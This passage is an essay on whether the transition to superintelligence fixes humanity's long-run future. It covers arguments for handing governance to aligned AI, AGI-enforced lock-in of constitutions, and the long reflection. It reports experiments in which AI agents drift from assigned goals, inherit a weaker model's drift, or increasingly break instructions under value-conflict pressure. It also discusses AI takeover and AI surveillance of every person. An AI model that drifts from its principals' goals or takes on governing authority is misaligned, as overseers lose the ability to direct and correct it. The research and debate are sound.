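The remaining argument, and the simplest, is that an aligned superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, diplomacy and designing institutions, so people could give it whatever problems are left. If so, every route that reaches aligned AI ends well, and only alignment is worth working on now. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a strong version of this argument. In a passage that Teslo quotes in *Handing over humanity* (2026), Alexander supposes that people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, and asks why they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

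This idea, known as handover, became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. The month before, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had lectured at Harvard on a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball urged the audience to reject this consensus, and said that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as a personal view rather than OpenAI's.

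Teslo had met the same resignation in San Francisco, from someone at a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over everybody. This person didn't prefer that outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

On 25 November, the news site Axios brought Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, into the dispute. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine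 human oversight. Mills also noted that Amodei had said in February that he wanted to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei's rivals took the other side, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elon Musk was less encouraging, repeating an old prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

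Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

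Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Nobody outside these companies knows how common the view is, and Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover is one observer's guess.

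None of the executives who spoke publicly defended letting AI govern. People disagree more deeply about whether anyone can prevent it. Mowshowitz thinks that every proposed alternative is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but thinks they will fail on the current path. Calling AI government inevitable implies that competition makes different routes converge, because whoever delegates more gets ahead and everyone ends up delegating. This argument is hard to reconcile with the hope that superintelligence will fix everything. If competition overrides whatever anyone decides, it will also override a wise machine's decisions, unless the machine has enough power to stop the competition.

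### Who gives the instructions

Even if the handover is willing and the AI is aligned, "as you see fit" is still an instruction, and what an AI sees fit to do depends on the values its makers gave it. An American system and a Chinese one could both be aligned and still turn the same request into two different worlds. Asking the AI to do what everyone would want on reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide whether "everyone" includes digital minds and what counts as reflection. The differences disappear only if all reasonable forms of reflection lead to the same place, and, as noted earlier, that claim is doubtful.

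It also matters when people give the instructions. In the first months, a superintelligence may answer to one company or one head of state. Ten years later, it might answer to an elected assembly, but if its first orders were to protect the existing distribution of power, the assembly may never get the chance to change them. (Some decisions may also come due before there is any superintelligence to consult.)

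Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks helps less than it seems to. An AI that assigns hospital beds is completing a task, but it follows a rule about which patients go first. If enough offices delegate enough tasks like this, whoever writes the rules is governing, whether that is a person or the AI.

MacAskill has roughly estimated how much alignment would leave undone, assuming an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or an AI takeover, and that a surviving future achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all the danger would add 20% of 10%, or two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72 points. These inputs are only MacAskill's opinions, and anyone who expects aligned AI to bring a near-best future by default will reject the 10%. But they need a reason for expecting this beyond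 alignment itself.

### Washing out

The most general objection is that the effects of what people do "wash out" over time, so that nothing done during the transition will make much difference in the very long run. This objection doesn't depend on the world reaching any particular end state, or on it settling down at all.

Suppose that in each century there is some fixed chance that a war, an invention or a new religion wipes out the effect of an earlier decision:

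| Chance of being wiped out, per century | Chance it survives 1,000 years | Chance it survives 10,000 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 100,000 years |

Even the duration in the bottom row is short for a civilisation that might last a billion years, and most political decisions surely belong nearer the top.

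But nobody knows the true rate, and averaging over the possibilities can give a much longer duration. Hanson says that "forever" isn't at issue, because any civilisation from Earth will have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. If he is right, and a decision has a 99% chance of facing the 10% rate and a 1% chance of lasting undisturbed until the aliens arrive, its average duration is about ten million years instead of a thousand. Nearly all of that comes from the 1%. Some people distrust any argument that depends so heavily on one unlikely case, but it does mean that showing that effects usually fade isn't enough to establish that different routes lead to the same end.

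Planners also need effects they can predict, a requirement included in MacAskill's conditions for persistent path-dependence. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, doesn't seem especially close to what people in the 1870s were hoping for. What those people did still affects us, but they could hardly have planned those effects. Ordinary politics may offer very few decisions whose effects are both lasting and foreseeable. People who think the AI transition fixes the outcome expect it to include several such decisions, because AI could remove most of the causes that have always weakened human arrangements over time.

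## The case that the transition fixes the outcome

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, makes the fullest case that the transition fixes the outcome. Every human arrangement so far has eventually changed or collapsed, but MacAskill argues against inferring that whatever people set up after AGI will do the same. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet it always settles in one slot. To tell whether it will bounce forever, one has to know what keeps it moving, because watching it bounce isn't enough.

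*AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, the more technical paper on which MacAskill builds, lists reasons societies have kept changing: foreign powers interfere, leaders die, new technologies favour new values, and subjects rebel. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

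Akhenaten wanted permanence but had no way to get it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human would be enough, even without superintelligence.

### A constitution with its own enforcer

MacAskill first imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily after AGI. (How a few people might get into that position is a separate question.) To make a constitution last, the dominant power would

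1. align an AGI, so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal,
2. empower the AGI, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases,
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, and
4. reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

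No earlier state could do the last of these. American judges have to work out what the framers of the Constitution would have meant. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them.

Storing the copies is the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps ten, each at a site with a 1% chance of losing its copy each year, and replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is one in a hundred billion billion. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would be a serious threat. Even a very large asteroid does most of its global damage by darkening the sky for a few years, and machines could run on nuclear power during that time.

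Aligning the AGI is much harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant power needs only a relatively easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive because the dominant power could ban its competitors. The AI's owners could also spend years studying how it works before they trusted it. If even this version of alignment is too hard, the likely result is a world that misaligned AI controls, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

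The institution would also have to deal with rebels, and could in principle assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for around $10 an hour, and the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody else could build weapons of mass destruction or leave for unclaimed parts of space.

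This kind of lock-in doesn't require a single dominant power. One country could set up the same system at home, which would matter permanently if it later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two rivals could sign a treaty that AI on both sides would enforce, provided each could inspect the other's AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country could also bind itself alone, for example by committing irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even though retaliating would hurt its own people too.

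### Rulers, children and selves

Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values on everyone else. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely.

It is unclear how much rulers' deaths have mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power for other reasons first. If so, immortality alone would do little to keep a ruler in power, and Stalin's copies would help him mainly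 by never plotting against him.

Values can also outlast the people who hold them. Most minds after AGI will probably be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would more likely approve of their rulers than secretly hate them, as people in dystopian novels usually do, because somebody would have designed them to approve. Such a regime would not need to spy on its subjects, since it would know that nobody would rebel.

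Free societies could make the same mistake with better intentions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who make sure their children share their values will stop it.

Adults might edit their own minds as well. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Under social pressure, ordinary people might make themselves permanently abhor whatever views their neighbours condemn. Some of these changes would remove any motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that desire. This affects the long-run future mainly if people who edit themselves also hold power for a very long time.

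### Fewer surprises

Even a regime with loyal enforcers can lose power because of events it didn't foresee. Inventions have often been the cause, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. But the number of important inventions may be limited. A technologically mature civilisation would have made them all, so no new device could upset its politics. Technological change would slow well before that point. Better forecasting would also help leaders avoid mistakes, and better engineering would protect the regime from droughts and epidemics.

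MacAskill expects an enormous burst of invention lasting years or decades. The institutions in place when it ends would face far fewer shocks than any earlier institutions.

Conquest could end too. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way to overcome them, but at technological maturity there is nothing left to invent. If star systems are then much easier to hold than to take, the result of the race described earlier would be permanent. Other ways of dividing them up would be just as lasting. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and if a committee worked out a fair allocation, nobody could easily undo its mistakes. Owners could later trade or give away star systems, but they would start from that initial division.

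The settlement of other star systems could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Of these mechanisms, space settlement depends least on anyone intending to fix the outcome. An AGI-enforced constitution would exist only if somebody wanted one, but a first allocation of the stars could last just because each owner prefers to keep what they have.

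### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can become permanent without having the means to guarantee that from the start. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first term, and that it halves the risk each term, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance that it never falls is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which comes to about 81%. Most of the danger is at the beginning, and a regime that survives its first two terms has a 95% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10%, the regime is certain to fall eventually. Other patterns are possible:

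| Risk of falling | Survives 10 terms | Survives 100 terms | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every term | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each term | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, shrinking by a tenth each term | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4, … | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each term until it reaches 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 0% |

A regime that removes only a tenth of its risk each term, rather than half, still has a 36% chance of lasting forever. But the risk has to keep shrinking fast enough, and in the fourth row it approaches zero too slowly. The bottom row adds one small danger that the regime can't reduce, such as a rare split among its leaders. That danger eventually brings the regime down, though a regime that survives until this is the only danger left would last another thousand terms on average. So halving assumes that every danger can be reduced toward zero,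 that rulers get better at ruling instead of becoming complacent, and that their opponents don't improve as quickly as they do.

In MacAskill's version, each term is twice as long as the last, and he doesn't attach risks to the terms. If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in each term, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms, which would take 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which would take more than ten million. Most people would call a regime that lasted that long permanent, even though this one would be certain to fall eventually.

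Past regimes did not usually become safer with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that, among 324 premodern states over five millennia, the risk of a state ending rose for about two hundred years and then levelled off. Washington State University's account of the study puts the upper limit for Chinese dynasties of the last two thousand years at around 300 years. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, so an emperor had about a 7% chance of losing the throne in any year, however long he had held it.

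The closest thing to escape velocity in the study of real regimes is Svolik's model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. In it, a dictator tries to take power from the ruling coalition while its members threaten a coup to stop him. The struggle can produce either a "contested" dictatorship or an "established" one, but even an established dictator grows old. If future regimes do reduce their risk every term, it will be because AI gives them something emperors lacked, and we can't tell from the historical record whether it will.

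MacAskill also concludes that the point of no return may come before any of the tools for making an outcome permanent exist. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions, the founders will have shaped the far future. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that this can happen without a grand plan, since a group might begin by protecting only its own position and start locking in particular laws or values later.

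### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from things other than human extinction or AI taking over. If variance falls by a third, the standard deviation, which measures the spread in the same units as the value itself, falls by only 18%. Someone in 2100 could then forecast the value of the future noticeably better than we can, but would still often be wrong.

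Forethought published the figure as MacAskill's personal judgement, without a model or data behind it, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. The figure depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

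Whether extinction and takeover account for most of the reduction depends on how good the surviving futures are. Suppose, for simplicity, that every future is either near-best or worthless, and that there is a 20% chance this century of a catastrophe that makes it worthless. If one surviving future in ten is near-best, finding out whether humanity has avoided the catastrophe removes only about 2% of the variance, because most surviving futures are worthless anyway. If nine in ten are near-best, it removes 64%. MacAskill thinks near-best futures are rare, so he looks elsewhere for most of the reduction. People who expect survivors to do well by default will disagree with him about where the reduction comes from, even if they agree that the total is about a third.

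He also has an argument for people who doubt that anything short of extinction can predictably affect the very long run. Many of them still want to prevent an AI takeover. But AI that took over would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so calling the takeover a long-run disaster means judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one for a very long time. It is hard to see why someone who can make that judgement would have no view about whether an American-led or a Chinese-led world would be better. They could answer that human societies differ much less from each other than from an AI civilisation. That may be true, but it only bears on how much the difference matters, and anyone who gives this answer has accepted that such effects can last.

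### Rivals

Karnofsky has long argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he lists lock-in among the weakest points in that argument. He finds it plausible that technology will remove ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the disorder that governments have never been able to control. Competition between societies looks harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad. A reader of Forethought's summary raised the same problem, suggesting that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until one destroyed the others, and natural selection would then determine the outcome.

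Karnofsky gives three ways this kind of competition could end. The first developer of AI that automates science might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and nobody else could then challenge it. The major powers might anticipate this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Any of these might or might not happen during the transition, so rivalry is a reason to think lock-in is uncertain rather than impossible.

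*AGI and Lock-in* also qualifies its strongest claim, which applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an agreement would be hard to reach because countries struggle to agree on much smaller things, although AI that both sides trust to enforce a bargain might make it easier.

Karnofsky thinks the transition would matter even without lock-in, because it would still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But it wouldn't fix the outcome, since billions of years of unpredictable events would follow.

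### Do AI systems keep their goals?

A perfectly preserved constitution is useless if the AGI enforcing it no longer shares its values. Error correction can protect the stored text, but it doesn't keep the AGI's values from changing as it learns. Human values seem to be bound up with habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change them, and the same may be true of AGI. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson gives this as one reason for disagreeing with MacAskill. He sees good grounds to doubt that an AGI would keep its values separate from the rest of its mind.

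Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest frequent resets, constant testing, and votes among many copies to keep an AI from drifting. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is about 1 in 3,400. But voting only protects against random drift, because a clever argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the other ten.

Researchers have begun to measure drift in existing AI models. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Over 54 runs, all six kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, and in the longest run these values survived more than 100 rewrites. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants stable AI, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.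 Each model's underlying network also stayed the same, so its training did not change between rewrites.

Other results suggest that starting values can matter less over time. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers assigned different values to AI agents that were trying to improve at programming tasks. When the agents could edit these values every round, the gap in test scores between the best and worst performers shrank about threefold. This result only concerns test scores, but it is what one would expect if the agents were editing away the differences in their values.

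*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports experiments in which models played simulated people with given values. On the stricter of two measures, between 1.9% and 6.4% of these characters drifted over a series of conversations, depending on the model. Those rates are low for a chatbot, but the drift would accumulate in an institution that lasted forever. If 1.9% of the remaining characters drifted in each series, about half would have drifted after 36 series. Many of the characters with moderate values also moved in the same direction, towards tradition and survival, so a majority vote would not correct the shift.

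*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with MacAskill's fourth step. The researchers told AI agents to maximise profit for a simulated hedge fund, while the agents also received messages urging them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A freshly reloaded original AGI would also need to read a record of what had happened since its creation, and that record might mislead it in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman foresaw a version of this problem, and propose giving several copies different briefings and comparing their verdicts.

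A constitution that protects several values would create more ways to subvert a constitutional AGI. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions over time when the pressure on them appealed to a safety-related value such as security or privacy. Someone could similarly try urging the AGI to break one article of its constitution for the sake of another.

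All of these experiments used models much weaker than AGI, and nobody had designed them to be permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that steering AI behaviour over many generations of systems would presumably be even harder than steering it in one generation. It also points out that people often want to be able to modify an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and an institution built to last would have to give up that ability.

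A sufficiently determined institution could also prevent drift more crudely, by keeping its AI away from any argument that causes trouble or by halting philosophy and technological progress altogether. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that would be compatible with complete stagnation. Drift is therefore most likely to prevent the lock-in of open-minded values, whose holders want to keep learning, and least likely to prevent the lock-in of a dogma.

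### From possible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that lock-in will be feasible. They accept that few people might choose to build an institution they could not change later. MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the long-run future once they can.

He gives many examples of rulers who tried to entrench their values. From 1209 to 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. These cases show that plenty of rulers want to make their values last, and the English one also shows how easily a successor could reverse their policies.

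AGI would strengthen the motive for lasting stability. Rulers who expect to live for centuries have selfish reasons to stay in power that long. Even a well-meaning government might think it reckless to leave fascists a chance of taking over later. Very rich societies could also make themselves stable without giving up much else. And because AI could cause centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, leaders who merely want to live out their lives in peace may have to make the world much more stable than it is now. Once they have done that, making the stability last far longer might take little extra effort.

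Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because an open society can close at any moment and may then never reopen. If the chance of closing were 1% per decade, the chance of closing at some point in a thousand years would be 63%. This argument implies that something will probably lock in eventually, but that could happen long after the transition. To argue that it will happen during the transition, MacAskill has to rely on the speed of an intelligence explosion and the motives it gives to people in power.

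A society can stay open indefinitely only if it keeps reducing the chance that it closes. As with the regime, a risk that starts at 1% per decade and halves each decade adds up to only about 2%, however long the society lasts. To keep the risk falling, an open society would need extremely durable protections.

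## The case for aiming at a good intermediate state

Someone can believe that the transition will determine the outcome and still not know which outcome to want. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill recommends working towards a society from which good destinations stay reachable, rather than aiming at a final destination or at the next urgent problem. He compares this to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but do know to climb to higher ground and look around.

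### What a viatopia needs

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an exact definition in a footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today by a very intelligent and well-informed observer. An outcome is a society's whole history, so the definition allows for the view that a dictator's seizure of power spoils whatever comes after it.

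MacAskill roughly estimates that we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Multiplying these gives today's world a score of about 8%. A society that had removed every threat to its survival but still expected to achieve only 10% of the best feasible value would score 10%, too low to qualify as a good intermediate state. A society with a 40% chance of destroying itself would score 54% and qualify if its survivors could expect to achieve 90%.

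To say what puts a society in a good position, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who listed "primary goods", such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a whole society might be

- material abundance,
- scientific knowledge and technology,
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition,
- the ability to gain from trade, and
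- very little risk of catastrophe.

These five conditions help with almost any goal, including a bad one. A permanent dictatorship with AGI enforcers could meet all of them. A second set of conditions therefore matters more. A wide range of futures should stay open, people should be able and willing to examine their values, better arguments should tend to win, and decision procedures should help people get what they value. These conditions should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

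Several readers on the forum were unconvinced. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia, and noted that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. MacAskill's example of a teenager, who can see the point of a good education without having chosen a career, is a fair answer to Mathers's question for the primary goods, but it helps less with the other conditions. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If so, they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning.

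### Blueprints and urgent problems

Utopians, in MacAskill's sense, work out the ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is poor, since most utopias described since Plato look dystopian to later readers, and ours probably would too. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he adds that some utopian movements of the 20th century did extraordinary harm.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic explanation of why this happens in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian planner has to fix the ultimate aim before acting. But Popper saw no rational method for settling disagreements about ultimate aims, so planners would end up settling them by force. Rebuilding a whole society also takes strong rule by a few people. Reform on that scale inconveniences many people, so the rulers learn to ignore complaints and then can't find out whether the plan is working.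 And because the work takes longer than one generation, later rulers may adopt a different ideal, which would make the suffering for the first one pointless.

Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", fighting the worst evils of the day by reforming one institution at a time. People agree more easily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal, and if a scheme such as unemployment insurance fails, the damage is limited and someone can fix it. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook "protopianism".

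MacAskill likes much of this but doesn't think it is enough for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to rank them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down and get better at coordinating first. A commenter called Simon asked where the two outlooks would recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers want most of the same goods. They may differ on the race for star systems. It harms nobody today, so piecemeal reformers wouldn't treat it as an urgent evil until it may be too late for the corrections Popper relied on.

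### The long reflection

The best-known proposal of this kind is older than the word "viatopia". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or anything equally final is very low. It would then take its time deciding what to do with the future before acting on that decision. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill pictured this deliberation as 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. That delay would be a thousandth of one per cent of the lifespan of a civilisation that might last a billion years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks proposals for periods ranging from centuries to perhaps a million years.

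The motive for aiming at a good intermediate state is fear of making a moral mistake on an enormous scale. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if a civilisation had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, it might have taken slavery with it, that sixty years ago it would have taken segregation, and that today it might take factory farming.

Supporters differ on whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence. Ord meant it to come before. In an ideally managed world, he says, people would develop narrower and safer tools and put off superintelligence until they could be sure the risk was low. MacAskill's viatopia comes after superintelligence, and he no longer assumes the reflection has to be long, because AI could do a huge amount of thinking quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might at some point drive more progress in a few years than humans could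 in 1,000.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) doubts that people mainly need more thinking. Dai thinks humans are easy to manipulate, bad at philosophy and mostly unaware of being bad at it, and that they will need a long process, which may fail, to fix these flaws before they can safely build very powerful AI. Ord replied that he sees thinking and self-correction as parts of the same thing. In his view, moral progress over the past three thousand years came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics and religion, and he mainly wants nobody to cut that process off.

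### When waiting is worth it

Suppose there are two possible end states, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Committing now is a coin flip, worth 50 on average. Waiting and studying the question would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, but the delay would reduce the value of either state by 10%. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, on average. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open, here 31, the option value.

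In this example, waiting is better than flipping a coin now if the later chance of choosing correctly, multiplied by the share of the value that survives the delay, is more than one half. If people learn nothing while they wait, waiting is worth only 45, which is less than flipping the coin now is worth.

The choice may also disappear while they think. Norman warns in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* that waiting may be a mistake if the window for human influence is closing fast. How much this matters depends on what happens when it closes:

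| Chance the window closes | Value of waiting if closure leaves nothing | Value of waiting if a rival then picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 81 |
| 20% | 65 | 74 |
| 40% | 49 | 67 |
| 60% | 32 | 59 |
| 90% | 8 | 49 |

If the window closing would leave nothing of value, committing at once (worth 50) becomes the better choice when the chance of closure exceeds about 38%. If a rival would instead pick one of the two end states at random, the threshold rises to 86%, because the rival's random choice is nearly as good as one's own.

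Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. In the example, if that rate continued and committing now would end the danger, waiting two centuries would be worth 56 and waiting three would be worth 47. A 10,000-year reflection would be worthwhile only if the risk stayed below about 0.5% per century, which helps explain why Ord wants security first. But a danger is a reason to commit early only if committing early would remove it, which rules out an asteroid that is equally likely to hit either way.

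### Making the world safe first

Stocker spells out the worry that making the world safe may require decisions people wanted to reflect on first. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be a momentous political choice. MacAskill hoped that the people doing the reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should alter themselves is surely one of the questions they would need to reflect on. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, most of whom would make sacrifices for the delay and never see the result. Much longer lives might keep people patient, but someone would first have to decide whether to extend human life that far.

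People would also be tempted to break the pause. Whoever settled the galaxy first might gain so much that waiting would seem foolish, and anyone who expected a rival to go first would have even less reason to wait. Ten powers that each had a 0.1% chance per century of breaking the pause would together create a risk of about 1% per century, roughly twice what the example allows.

*Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a more general version of this objection. If nearly every step towards safety costs some freedom to choose later, dividing the future into a safety stage and a reflection stage may not make sense. Ord accepts that his two stages are a simplification but would still deal with the current dangers before reflecting. Dai suspects that the order is backwards, because people as flawed as we are could ruin the process from the inside, and might not be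 secure until those flaws were nearly corrected.

Safety measures differ in how much they rule out. If two nuclear powers sign a treaty to cut their arsenals and admit each other's inspectors, the world becomes safer and either country can still withdraw. A world government that commands the only army is much harder to undo. Anyone aiming for viatopia should prefer a treaty where one would control the danger, so Stocker's objection is most serious for dangers that no reversible measure can control.

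### Who would enforce the wait, and who would end it

Hanson worries mainly about the authority that a long reflection would need. Many irreversible changes come from small local choices that happen to push in the same direction, and within a few decades these can add up to something too hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war would. People who grew up in such a static world might come to think it ideal. And if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

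Ord calls part of this a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill proposed only to delay radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, not to ban all new technology. Such a delay would still take a global authority, but a much smaller one than Hanson describes. The delay wouldn't stop the small choices from adding up, but Ord wants ordinary moral and political change to continue anyway.

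Even a limited pause might make the reflection worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* made the related point that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps is sound only 37% of the time.

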